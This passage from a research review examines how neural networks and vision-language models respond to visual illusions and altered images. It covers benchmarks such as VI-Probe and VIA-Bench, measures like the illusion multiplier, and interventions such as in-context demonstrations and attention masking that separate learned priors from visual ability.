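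The two groups agreed about the original network but disagreed about how far its behaviour generalises. Watanabe and colleagues had averaged their results over seven stages of training, which shows that the effect persisted once it had appeared, but not that training from a new random start would produce it again. People also vary. In an early study of a related illusion, which Kirubeswaran and Storrs cite, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw it in the less common direction or saw it alternate. But variation among people can't explain why every network failed on the greyscale picture. Poor training is also an unlikely explanation, because the networks that predicted video better tended to predict slightly less illusory motion.

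The best evidence for the predictive account comes from new illusions. In *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans*, Sinapayen and Watanabe used PredNet to search for patterns that should appear to move, and their survey of 293 people in March 2025 confirmed that they did. This is a real prediction, but its success was not due to PredNet alone. The search also used a scoring rule that the researchers had tuned by trial and error, and under other rules it produced images in which PredNet predicted motion but people saw none.

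The same illusion also has a much simpler explanation. In *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (2020), Bach and Atala-Gérard reproduced it with an array of standard motion detectors whose outputs level off for strong signals. Their model has no free parameters, doesn't need to learn to predict anything, and accounts for the weak reversed motion that people see at certain grey levels.

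The ten retrained networks suggest a way to diagnose an error by comparing retrained copies of a model. An error that appears in every copy probably comes from the data, the design or the training goal. If it appears in only some copies, the data can't fully explain it, and it may be a flaw in an individual trained model.

### Generative models and altered faces

Turning the eyes and mouth of a face upside down makes it look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice if the altered face is then turned upside down. This effect is called the Thatcher illusion. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested whether 25 image and video generators have a similar bias.

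These generators learn by recovering images or video from noisy versions, and their loss measures how badly they do it. A low loss suggests that an image is likely under the distribution the model has learned, so the loss offers a rough measure of the model's prior. Unfortunately, it also depends heavily on how complex the picture is, and the loss for single images had little correlation with human ratings. Fukiage therefore used the difference between the altered picture and the original:

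$$u = L(\text{altered}) - L(\text{original})$$

The test used 140 faces, each shown upright and inverted. People rated the naturalness of every picture, and Fukiage put the human and model differences on comparable scales. For people, the alteration had an average effect of 2.73 on upright faces and 1.09 on inverted ones. For the 25 models, the median effects were 2.24 and 0.84. Across individual pairs, the median correlation between a model's loss differences and the human ratings was 0.75.

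A second set of rendered scenes had inconsistent shadows, reflections or lighting. The median correlation on these scenes was only 0.33, although the best model reached 0.64. The models also responded weakly to reflections of the wrong colour, which people found clearly unnatural. Larger models were more sensitive to altered reflections but did not agree with people about them any better.

Most photographs show faces upright, so a prior learned from images could naturally explain the face result. But many of the generators had also learned from captions, and their training data may reflect human preferences about which pictures look good. The cleanest evidence comes from models trained only on ImageNet pictures and class labels, the best of which reached a correlation of 0.58 on the faces. Fukiage used existing models and so could not separate the effects of data, size and design. Training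 a generator mostly on inverted faces would be a more direct test, because the bias should reverse if the prior is responsible.

### Changing the training images

Experiments of this kind exist for simpler biases. Researchers change the training images but keep the network's design, task and learning procedure the same, so if the bias changes, the images must be at least part of the cause. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between the network's biases and people's. The method can also produce biases that people don't have, which a coincidental resemblance could not explain.

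People notice small changes in tilt most easily near vertical and horizontal, the most common orientations in natural scenes. This is a bias in sensitivity and not itself an illusion, but uneven sensitivity can lead to biased estimates, as in the efficient-coding account of the size-weight illusion. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set*, trained 12 copies of the image classifier VGG-16. Four learned from upright photographs, four from photographs rotated by 22.5° and four from photographs rotated by 45°. The researchers measured the sensitivity of each unit to an orientation $\theta$ as

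$$\text{FI}(\theta) = \frac{f'(\theta)^2}{v(\theta)}$$

where $f'$ is how quickly the unit's average response changes with orientation and $v$ is the variance of its responses. Added up over the units in a layer, this was highest near the orientations that were most common in each network's training set. The 22.5° result is particularly convincing, because the grid of pixels has no axis or diagonal at that angle.

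Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found the human-like pattern in three other trained networks, including a vision transformer. Untrained networks lacked it, and shuffling a trained network's weights destroyed it. Training on photographs rotated by 45° made networks more sensitive to diagonals, but some extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal remained. The team traced part of this to the way some network designs combine overlapping regions of a square grid. The grid should not affect colour, so they repeated the experiment with hue. When they shifted every hue in the training images by 90°, the network's sensitivity to hue shifted to match.

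Benjamin and colleagues also explain why common features get an advantage, using the example of a network that only has to reproduce its input, $\hat{X} = WX$. It would do this perfectly if $W$ were the identity matrix, which is equally sensitive to everything. But gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns each component of the images at a rate proportional to its standard deviation in the data. The network therefore learns common, highly variable features first, and training stops before it has learned the rest equally well. Uneven data and finite training are enough to produce this bias, even when the network has enough capacity to avoid it.

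### The same bias from a different prior

Changing the training data can also show that researchers have attributed an illusion to the wrong statistic. According to the slow-speed account, faint patterns seem to move slowly because slow motion is more common. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a small network on photographs moving at eight speeds, with equal numbers of examples at each. Slow motion was therefore no more common than fast motion in the training data, but the network still underestimated the speed of faint patterns. It also reproduced the illusion in which a faint, thin rhombus seems to move diagonally.

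The cause was a link between speed and contrast. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so when the photograph moves slowly behind a small window, the brightness at each point changes little from frame to frame. Faster motion makes the brightness vary more, which gives the sequence higher contrast overall. Low contrast is therefore weak evidence of slow motion. When Rideaux and Welchman reversed this link in the training data, the new network judged faint patterns to be faster. When they kept the link but made fast motion more common than slow, the bias towards slow speeds remained.

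Eight people also judged patterns whose speed fluctuated. If people had a general prior for slow motion, any uncertainty about speed should make a pattern seem slower. The fluctuation made their judgments less consistent than low contrast did, but only low contrast produced a clear bias. Eight people are too few to rule out a small effect, and the network results show only that the contrast link is sufficient to cause the bias, not that the brain uses it. A developer who blamed a slow-speed prior might add more fast motion to the training data, but doing so did not remove the error in this network.

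## Testing vision-language models with illusions and altered images

Unlike the networks in the previous section, which learned from images alone, VLMs can copy errors from written accounts of illusions, because their training data include the famous figures and explanations of them. If a VLM answers that the two discs in the Ebbinghaus illusion are the same size, it may have compared them, or it may have recognised the figure and repeated the explanation. If it answers that one disc looks larger, it may be making the same error as people or repeating a different part of the explanation. Neither a right nor a wrong answer about a famous figure therefore shows whether the model used the picture, so testers alter the picture or remove parts of it.

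### Familiar things with one detail changed

Vo and colleagues took things that VLMs know well and changed one detail in each. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all released in the first half of 2025.

| Domain | Alteration | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% |
| Logos | A changed element, such as an extra stripe | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% |
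| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | Original figures, and versions with the opposite answer | 50.87% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% |

The models recognised the unaltered subjects and answered every question about them correctly. One altered picture shows a shoe with four stripes in the style of the Adidas logo, which has three. Four of the five models counted three stripes. The fifth, o3, counted four but still identified the logo as Adidas when asked a separate question.

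The 17.05% average over the seven domains, which Vo and colleagues describe as counting accuracy, includes yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which guessing would score 50%. Without the illusion domain, the average is 11.4%.

Of all the answers, 75.70% matched the usual answer and only 7.25% were wrong in some other way. Errors that come from a prior should cluster like this, but the clustering doesn't show that the models could have counted correctly without the prior. Vo and colleagues tested this by removing the background, for example by cropping a picture of an animal to its legs. The share of usual answers fell by about 41 points to 35.12%, but accuracy rose by only 21 points to 38.14%, and other wrong answers rose to 26.74%. The familiar subject had therefore caused much of the error, but it had also hidden a weakness in counting.

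The team also examined a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using the output of the model's vision encoder, which turns pixels into tokens. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time, compared with 49.71% for the full model, which is no better than chance. The full model answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder registers the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

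That may be only part of the explanation. An image generator had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing. The full model also scored only 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, although the same kind of classifier reached 99.42%. Common knowledge doesn't favour four rectangles over five, so the model was failing to use visual information even when it had no prior to override that information.

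The patterned grids show that a model's expectation need not be a remembered fact. Vo and colleagues drew the grids from scratch, so no training text could have described them. Still, 43.45% of the models' counts matched the number the surrounding cells suggested.

### Pictures that only look like illusions

In *The illusion-illusion* (2024), Ullman applied a similar idea to illusions. An "illusion-illusion" is a picture that resembles a famous illusion but looks the way it really is. According to Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Ullman's results suggest that even the best models of the time could respond to such pictures differently from people. But Ullman tested no human participants and was the only person to interpret the models' free-form answers.

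Shinozaki and colleagues compared the models with 52 people and gave the models fixed answer options. They also removed an ambiguity from earlier tests by asking separately which circle *is* bigger and which *appears* bigger. On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75.0% of the pictures and Claude 3.5 for 60.7%, compared with 62.5% for people. These two models, both from 2024, seemed to understand illusions about as well as people do.

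The researchers then made fake versions of the illusions, in which the circle that appears bigger really is bigger. They tested each model on the fake versions of the illusions it had got completely right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 14.3% of these, and Claude 3.5 for none. The models usually answered that the circles appear different but are actually the same size, which is the textbook explanation of the real illusion. The typical human answers were right for every fake.

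A human-like illusion can't explain this error. In the fake Ebbinghaus figure, the surrounding circles exaggerate a real difference, so a model that shared the illusion should have detected it more easily. Recall of the illusion's usual explanation fits much better, at least for GPT-4o, which got both questions right for 52.4% of the fakes once the researchers removed the surrounding elements. Claude 3.5 reached only 11.8% even then. Its remaining errors need another explanation because there was no illusion left to recognise, and Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that it generally tends to judge two shapes as the same. The samples are small: 21 pictures for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5.

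The human data also showed that one test was invalid. In the Ponzo illusion, converging lines should make two equal bars look unequal, but only 28.9% of participants saw a difference in the team's version, so the researchers dropped it. Without the human data, they would have marked models wrong for not reporting an illusion that most people didn't see either.

### Matched controls and the illusion multiplier

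A model that answers "the same" may be recalling an explanation of the illusion, or it may have missed a small difference. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VI-Probe, a test designed to distinguish these two cases. It covers 27 illusions, and the main results are for 15 models, including several leading models from 2025.

Each illusion comes in four main versions. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, the *original* figure has two central circles of the same size. The *altered* figure keeps the surrounding circles but makes the central circles differ in size by one of ten amounts. Both figures have a matched control without the surrounding circles.

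Sun and colleagues also asked every question in two opposite forms, such as whether the circles are the same and whether they are different. A model got credit for a picture only if both answers were right, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 0% and one that guesses scores 25%. This mattered for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which gave the same answer to both forms 46.82% of the time. GPT-5 gave opposite answers to the two forms 92.32% of the time, but both were right for only 61.24% of the pictures, so many of its answers were consistent but wrong.

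GPT-5's accuracy was 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. The second score is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the errors are systematic. The average of the two scores is about 48%, which looks like the result of a model that is merely unsure. Most of the other models also averaged between 46% and 49%, even when their scores on the two versions were quite different from GPT-5's.

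To compare the fall in accuracy with the fall on the controls, Sun and colleagues define an "illusion multiplier":

$$R = \frac{|\text{accuracy on originals} - \text{accuracy on altered illusions}|}{|\text{accuracy on original controls} - \text{accuracy on altered controls}|}$$

(They add 0.001 to the denominator so that it can't be zero.) GPT-5 fell from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls, so

$$R = \frac{91.72 - 4.45}{96.55 - 52.24} = \frac{87.27}{44.31} = 1.97$$

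Sun and colleagues interpret a value well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides the picture, because the alteration harms performance more when the famous pattern is present. They take a value near 1 to suggest that memory and vision compete, and a value below 1 to suggest that the model's basic vision is weak.

| Model | Illusions: original → altered | Controls: original → altered | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
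| GPT-5 | 91.72% → 4.45% | 96.55% → 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% → 27.55% | 88.97% → 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% → 15.55% | 89.31% → 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% → 14.07% | 74.48% → 10.72% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini (size illusions only) | 19.83% → 66.94% | 94.21% → 53.31% | 1.15 |

The 44-point fall on the controls shows that recall does not fully explain the errors, even for GPT-5. Two circles on a blank background are not a famous illusion, so the model has no known explanation to repeat. GPT-5 still failed on 47.8% of the altered controls, half its 95.6% failure rate on the altered illusions.

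The design of the test partly explains why. In 25 of the 27 illusions, the targets in the original image are equal, straight, parallel or aligned. A model that misses small differences, or tends to judge things as the same, will therefore do well on the originals and badly on the altered versions, whether or not it knows the illusion. Asking the question in two forms corrects for a tendency to answer "yes", but not for a tendency to judge things as the same.

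The four accuracies in the table are more informative than the ratio $R$. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 62 points when the researchers altered the illusions and Claude Opus 4.1 lost 40, but their values of $R$ are almost equal because the Qwen model also lost more on the controls. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a tiny $R$ mainly because it did so badly on the original illusions that its accuracy could hardly fall. GPT-4o-mini has an $R$ above 1 even though it did much better on the altered illusions than on the originals, because the formula ignores the sign of each change.

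Sun and colleagues also measured accuracy at different sizes of alteration. GPT-5 stayed between 0% and 5% on the illusions at every level, which they interpret as complete override. However, its accuracy on the controls fell from 70% to 25% as the alterations got stronger, even though bigger differences should be easier to see. They also report a constant gap of about 62 points between the two curves, which can't be right if one falls by 45 points and the other stays flat. The flat illusion curve is hard to interpret until someone explains the control results.

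In another version, the team drew alignment marks or measurement grids on the size illusions. Accuracy rose on the originals for 13 of the 15 models and fell on the altered versions for 13 of the 15. The marks seem to have pushed most models towards answering "same", since accuracy should have risen on both kinds of picture if the marks had helped the models to measure.

### When the model draws its own evidence

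Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini 3 Flash family. On pictures from VI-Probe, the models' accuracy without tools was nearly perfect for the originals and well below chance for the altered versions. They think the cause is an imbalance in the training data, since almost every picture online that looks like an illusion really is one.

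The model could then draw on the pictures. In the Hering illusion, rays in the background make straight lines look bowed, and in the altered version the lines are actually curved. The model usually drew a straight reference line in the right place, but it often answered that the target line was straight even when that line visibly curved away from the reference.

Wang and Wang conclude that the model has the evidence but fails to infer the right answer from it. That is plausible, but placing a reference line only requires the model to locate the target. To answer correctly, it must also detect the gap between the two lines, which it may be unable to do.

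A colour test avoids this problem because a tool gives the model the colours as numbers. When two grey patches differed by one step on a scale of 256, the model reported the difference and then called the colours "effectively the same". Poor vision can't explain that answer, but it isn't obviously an error either, because nobody would notice such a small difference. Image compression can also shift a colour by several steps, so two patches drawn in the same grey may no longer match in the file. The correct answer then depends on whether the question is about the drawing, the file or what a person would see.

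### Taking the evidence away

Testers can also check for learned priors by removing the object they ask about. Sun and colleagues did this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. They deleted the lines, kept the arrowheads and still asked whether the lines were equal. Thirteen of the 15 models gave the textbook answer, that the lines were equal, in at least 64% of cases, and GPT-5 did so every time.

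This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the gaps between the arrowheads can still be compared. The Ebbinghaus version is a better test because removing the central circles leaves nothing to measure. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini still gave the textbook answer every time, while eleven of the other models never did.

A model that relies on a prior when evidence is missing may still follow the evidence when it is present, as a sensible observer should. Qwen3-VL-235B gave the textbook answer to 73% of the Müller-Lyer pictures without lines, but it was right 99% of the time when the lines were present and differed in length. Removing the evidence shows which answer the prior favours, but testing whether the prior is too strong requires a picture that contradicts it.

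In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) went further and gave GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, only the text of the questions, without the pictures. Their VIA-Bench has 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and about anomalies such as a hand with six fingers. GPT-4-Turbo scored 39.61%, compared with 29.13% expected from random guessing.

It scored 87.95% on the motion illusions without the pictures. These questions can be answered from their wording alone, because nothing in a still picture can really move. Several models that did receive the pictures scored much lower, including GPT-4o at 20.13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 46.54%. They may have described how the pictures look instead of what is physically there. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B to think step by step raised its score on these questions from 79% to 94%, but Hou and colleagues found that the model reached its answers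 by reasoning about still images in general. A high score in this category is therefore weak evidence of visual ability.

On the anomalies, the text-only model scored 2.85%, far below the 28.45% expected from guessing. Answers based on common knowledge would produce a score this low, since the usual answer is wrong for a hand with six fingers. But every question had a "Not sure" option, which was never correct and is a reasonable choice for a model without a picture. Counting the "Not sure" answers separately would show how much of the low score came from a prior.

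People scored 93.30% on VIA-Bench, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, scored 69.23%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Hou and colleagues scored every answer twice, once with a program that looked for an option label and once with a language model as judge, and averaged the results. On the motion illusions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.87% with the program and 99.36% with the judge, so most of its apparent errors there were probably formatting problems. Across all six categories, it averaged 64.8% with the program and 73.7% with the judge. On the anomalies, its two scores were within a point of each other, at about 44%, compared with 87.45% for people, so the scoring method doesn't explain that gap.

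### What is there and how it looks

The most thorough of these studies, Watanabe's *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 25 illusions. Watanabe drew the illusions from scratch, varying colours, sizes and layouts so that no image copied a published one. Each illusion has a normal version, a version with the misleading elements reversed, and a matched control without them. There are four drawings of each version, for a total of 300 images.

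The models answered questions about every image at eight levels of instruction:

| Level | What the prompt adds or asks |
|---|---|
| −1 | A false fact, such as that the bottom line is slightly longer |
| 0 | A neutral question: which line looks longer? |
| 1 | A warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | A question about the physical fact: which line is actually longer? |
| 3 | The information that the figure is an illusion |
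| 4 | The kind of illusion |
| 5 | The name of the illusion |
| 6 | The true answer, followed by the question of which line looks longer |

At every level except level 2, the question is how the picture looks. Watanabe used three wordings at each level, repeated each question 16 times, and ran both models with extended reasoning ("thinking") off and on. This gave 460,800 answers in October 2026.

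A simple count of illusion answers would be misleading, because a model might just prefer the word "top". For the 13 illusions in which the model has to choose between two sides, Watanabe therefore ignores answers of "same" and computes

$$D = \frac{n_{\text{illusion side}}}{n_{\text{illusion side}} + n_{\text{other side}}}$$

over the normal and reversed images together. Reversing the misleading elements moves the illusion to the other side. A model that always answers "top" is then right about the illusion's direction in half the cases, which gives $D = 0.5$. A value near 1 means that the answers follow the misleading elements.

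The other 12 illusions have yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lines look parallel. For these Watanabe subtracts the answers to the controls, which gives the *stimulus effect*:

$$\Delta = P(\text{illusion answer} \mid \text{illusion}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{control})$$

If a model answers "yes, it moves" as often for the control as for the illusion, $\Delta$ is 0.

When asked about the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusion answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When asked about appearance, the models gave the illusion answer in 71% to 89% of cases, even after the prompt had stated the true answer. With the true answer stated, $D$ was 0.85 for Sonnet with thinking, and 16 of the 25 illusions showed an effect of the stimulus. For Haiku without thinking, $D$ was 0.55, close to what a mere preference for one side would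 produce.

The illusions could override a false claim about which side was larger. On control images, Sonnet usually went along with the claim, choosing the other side only 16% of the time. On the illusions, where the claim always contradicted the illusion, the answers that named a side mostly went with the illusion ($D$ between 0.81 and 0.87 across the four settings).

People also go on seeing an illusion after they learn the truth, but Watanabe warns against concluding that the models see it as people do. The models may have learned how people describe such figures, and $D$ can't rule this out. A model that locates the disc with small neighbours and applies the rule that such a disc looks larger will get $D = 1$ without any distortion in its vision. Its answer depends on the picture, but this isn't an illusion in the human sense.

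The results for physical facts have a similar gap. In the two-sided illusions, "the same" is both the true answer and the textbook one, so a model could pass by reciting it. Watanabe did include real differences of 10%, but only in controls without the misleading elements. Three of the four settings identified these differences at least 99% of the time, and Haiku without thinking did so 77% of the time. Watanabe didn't test a famous pattern with a real difference in it, the combination GPT-5 failed on in VI-Probe. The newer models may well handle it, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

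In five cases, the controls showed that the models were recognizing the figure. The Pinna–Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern seem to move, but their controls don't. The models said the controls moved or shimmered 94–100% of the time, and were just as likely to call the control for the Fraser spiral a spiral. They reported a triangle in 90–100% of the Kanizsa controls, in which the notched discs that normally suggest a triangle face outwards. In a check before the main run, the models named the illusion and its typical answer in their summarized reasoning before they responded.

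The fifth case is the Rotating Snakes, whose control looks still to people. Both models reported rotation in the control at least 92% of the time. When asked which way the real illusion rotates, Sonnet with thinking gave the direction people see ($D = 0.99$), while Haiku gave the same direction for every picture. Haiku's answer probably came from recognising the figure. Sonnet recognised the figure too, but it also used the arrangement of light and dark that determines the direction.

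When a model gives the illusion answer to every control, $\Delta$ can't rise above 0 even if the picture has some effect. The result for the other four figures therefore shows that recognition is enough to produce the answer, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the picture. A question about direction or strength, like the one for the Rotating Snakes, might still reveal an effect.

### How much evidence it takes to overcome a prior

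Most of these tests check whether a model's prior overrides the visual evidence. *Quantifying Semantic Priors vs Visual Evidence in Visual Language Models* measures how much visual evidence it takes to overcome the prior. Its dataset, IlluQuant, continuously varies how closely a picture resembles a familiar illusion and how strong the visual evidence against the usual answer is. The study fits *psychometric curves*, which researchers on human vision use to describe how the probability of an answer changes with the strength of a stimulus.

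A simple version shows what such a curve can reveal. Let $x$ be the real difference between two lines, in per cent, and let $\pi_0$ be the prior in favour of "the same", measured in log odds as in the example of the peacock. If each $s$ per cent of difference adds one unit of evidence, the probability that the model reports a difference is

$$P(\text{different}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x/s - \pi_0)}}$$

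This reaches 50% when $x = s\,\pi_0$. A model with sharp vision and a strong prior ($s = 2$, $\pi_0 = 4$) reaches 50% at a difference of 8%, and so does a model with poor vision and a weaker prior ($s = 4$, $\pi_0 = 2$). Because their thresholds are the same, we need the slope to tell them apart. At a difference of 12%, the first model reports it 88% of the time and the second 73%. A stronger prior shifts the curve sideways without changing its slope, while poorer vision both shifts and flattens it.

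IlluQuant's results are consistent with this pattern. Models were substantially more likely to err in favour of the prior when an image more closely resembled a familiar illusion, and the visual evidence had to be several times stronger to offset even part of this effect. These results are more useful to a developer than a single accuracy score because they indicate how far an image must depart from the usual case before the model reports the difference.

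### Repeated tries and close variants

The scores in this section span more than two years of models, and the older ones are weak evidence about current systems. GPT-5, which scored 4.45% on altered illusions, is a 2025 model. Some weaknesses have lasted, though, such as trouble with unusual counts, which Sonnet 5 still had in the 2026 *CounterCount* tests.

Asking a model the same question several times helps to distinguish causes of error that look the same in a single answer. Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 each of their questions five times. On average, 93% of a model's answers to a question were identical, and at least one of the five was right for only 27% of the questions. Errors this consistent suggest a fixed cause, such as a strong prior or a missing ability. When a model gets a question wrong only some of the time, the evidence and the prior may be closely balanced,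 or the model may be guessing.

The same reasoning applies to high scores. Suppose two models each score 97% on a single try. One always fails on the same 3% of questions, so it still scores 97% when it has to be right on all five tries. The other has a 3% chance of failing on each try, so it is right five times in a row on only about 86% of questions, since $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. The two models would need different repairs, but they would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark.

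If a model is right about one picture and wrong about a nearly identical one, its first answer probably depended on something that changed between them. The original and altered illusions in VI-Probe are an extreme case because the change reverses the correct answer.

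## Changing the prompt or the model's internals to find the cause of an error

An error that a model repeats on every try probably has a fixed cause, but the cause could be a strong prior or a missing ability. To tell them apart, researchers change the prompt or the calculations inside the model and see whether the error goes away. If a small change that teaches the model nothing new corrects the error, the model had the ability and something was suppressing it. If no change short of retraining corrects it, the ability was probably missing. Psychologists similarly distinguish competence, what someone can do, from performance, what they do on one occasion.

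Wang and colleagues, who supplied the three-legged peacock, describe a model as choosing among several routes to an answer. Suppose there are only two. With probability $w$ the model counts the legs in the picture, and its count is right with probability $g$. Otherwise it recalls the usual number, which is right for every ordinary animal and wrong for every altered one. Its accuracy is then

$$\text{altered pictures: } wg \qquad\qquad \text{ordinary pictures: } wg + (1 - w)$$

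An intervention that only redirects the model raises $w$ and leaves $g$ alone. Here is what happens if $w$ rises from 20% to 80%:

| Visual ability | Altered pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable ($g$ = 90%) | 18% → 72% | 98% → 92% |
| Weak ($g$ = 30%) | 6% → 24% | 86% → 44% |

Giving up recall makes a model with reliable vision much more accurate on altered pictures and only slightly less accurate on ordinary ones. A model with weak vision still can't get above 30% on altered pictures, and its accuracy on ordinary ones falls sharply.

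### Solved examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues redirected models by placing solved examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the real question. Each demonstration consists of a picture, a question and the right answer. The model's weights stay the same.

The five tasks are counting an animal's legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Each task has three settings. The *complex* setting, which is the main test, has 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. The *simple* setting uses abstract figures with no usual answer, such as circles to count. The *no-prior* setting also uses abstract figures, but they are described as "target shapes", so the model must work out from the demonstrations which shapes to count. Some of these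 questions have no clear answer without demonstrations, so Wang and colleagues treat gains in this setting only as a sign that the model can learn a task.

They also balanced the demonstrations so that each possible answer appeared about equally often, which kept a model from raising its score by copying the most common one. In the complex setting, they mixed ordinary and altered pictures as evenly as they could. Every score with demonstrations is an average over ten different sets of demonstrations.

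With 16 demonstrations, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32B version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This difference is the main argument against the explanation that the demonstrations only taught the models how to format an answer. Both kinds of picture come with the same question and the same answer format, so a model that had learned only the format should have improved about equally on both.

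Accuracy on ordinary pictures starts higher, which leaves less room for a gain, but the 32B model started at 86.9% on them and did not improve at all. On the colour task, the demonstrations lowered its accuracy on ordinary animals from 91.7% to 87.9% and raised it on altered ones from 70.0% to 96.7%, removing 89% of its errors on the altered animals. The direction of this asymmetry is more certain than its size, because the published figures don't fully agree. The same colour gain appears elsewhere as 15.3 points instead of 26.7.

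The direction task is the weakest of the five. All of its altered pictures show objects facing up or down and none of its ordinary ones do, so it can't distinguish a prior about a particular object from a general bias against answering "up" or "down".

In earlier tests, Vo and colleagues had found that demonstrations barely helped. Wang and colleagues attribute that result to using too few demonstrations, with too little variety in their answers.

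### Did the demonstrations teach a shortcut?

About half the demonstrations in the complex setting showed altered pictures. A model could have learned from them that the usual answer is often wrong in this test, which would be a new shortcut rather than a recovered ability.

Avoiding the usual answer can explain only some of these results. The counting task has five possible answers, so a model that avoided the usual one and guessed among the other four would be right on 25% of the altered pictures. Qwen3-VL 32B rose from 4.2% to 35.8%, which is not far above that, so this shortcut may explain a good part of its counting gain. Google's Gemma-4 31B rose from 21.3% to 70.1%, well above what the shortcut would give. On the colour task, which has six possible answers, the shortcut would give 20%, and Qwen3-VL 32B scored 96.7%. A model that always avoided the usual answer would also fail on nearly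 every ordinary picture, but Qwen3-VL 32B lost only 7.0 points on ordinary counting.

Demonstrations that show plain shapes instead of animals give a cleaner test, because plain shapes have no usual count that the model could learn to disregard. Sixteen pictures of shapes, labeled with their counts, raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on the animal-leg questions from 32.1% to 43.5%. That is about half the gain from animal demonstrations, which raised it to 54.4%.

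A longer prompt was not enough either. When Wang and colleagues replaced the demonstration pictures with blank images, counting accuracy fell to 28.4%, and demonstrations about traffic signs lowered it to 25.2%. They also shuffled the answers among the demonstrations in the simple setting. The 235B model's accuracy dropped from 81.1% to 57.5%, so it was using the link between picture and answer. The accuracy of the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, hardly changed, which suggests that it made little use of the demonstrations' content. If demonstrations don't improve the accuracy of a model that small, the result is poor evidence about its perception.

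### Hiding the tokens that support the prior

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the prior's influence directly. They used two existing methods, the logit lens and LatentLens, to find the words that best matched each image token's internal representation. For each token they kept up to 50 of the closest matches, cutting the list where the match scores levelled off. In the peacock picture, a token counted as a *prior cue* if its list included "peacock", and as a *grounding cue*, meaning that it supported the right answer, if its list included "legs". Tokens that matched both counted as prior cues.

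They then blocked the model's attention to the prior cues while it produced its answer, without giving it any demonstrations. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of randomly chosen tokens that were neither kind of cue. The scores below cover ordinary and altered pictures together.

| Model and task | Unchanged | Random tokens hidden | Prior cues hidden | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
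| Gemma-4 31B, counting | 40.9% | 36.5% | 58.8% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-4 31B, colour | 82.5% | 82.5% | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| Gemma-4 31B, shape | 92.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, counting | 32.1% | 28.2% | 46.3% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, colour | 80.3% | 83.8% | 95.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, shape | 86.4% | 79.2% | 92.6% | 94.5% |

I find no better evidence of suppression in the study than this, because a mask only takes information away.

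The mask can't show the model an answer or a pattern to copy. On ordinary animals, it lowered Qwen3-VL 32B's counting accuracy from 68.2% to 63.5%. It should have raised accuracy there too if hiding the peacock's body simply made the legs easier to pick out. A small loss would be expected if the hidden tokens had been supplying the usual number.

With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, the reverse mask, which hides the grounding cues, cut counting accuracy from 54.4% to 24.3% and colour accuracy from 92.2% to 68.2%. The improved answers therefore depended on what was visible in the picture. The demonstrations also shifted the model's attention from prior cues to grounding cues, but that shift alone wouldn't show that either kind of cue caused the answer.

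Questions about direction and position have no single usual answer, so the researchers used the object's name as a stand-in for the prior. Hiding the name's tokens gave a smaller improvement of 1.7 to 6.1 points.

### Where the demonstrations stopped helping

The same method gave a different result on 450 pictures of plain shapes, with 50 pictures for each count from 8 to 16. Demonstrations helped at some counts but not others, and they lowered accuracy at 10 and 15. Plain shapes have no usual number to override, so the obstacle is more likely to be counting itself, which this report would class as a fault. With only one to eight circles, Qwen3-VL 32B scored 93.8% without demonstrations.

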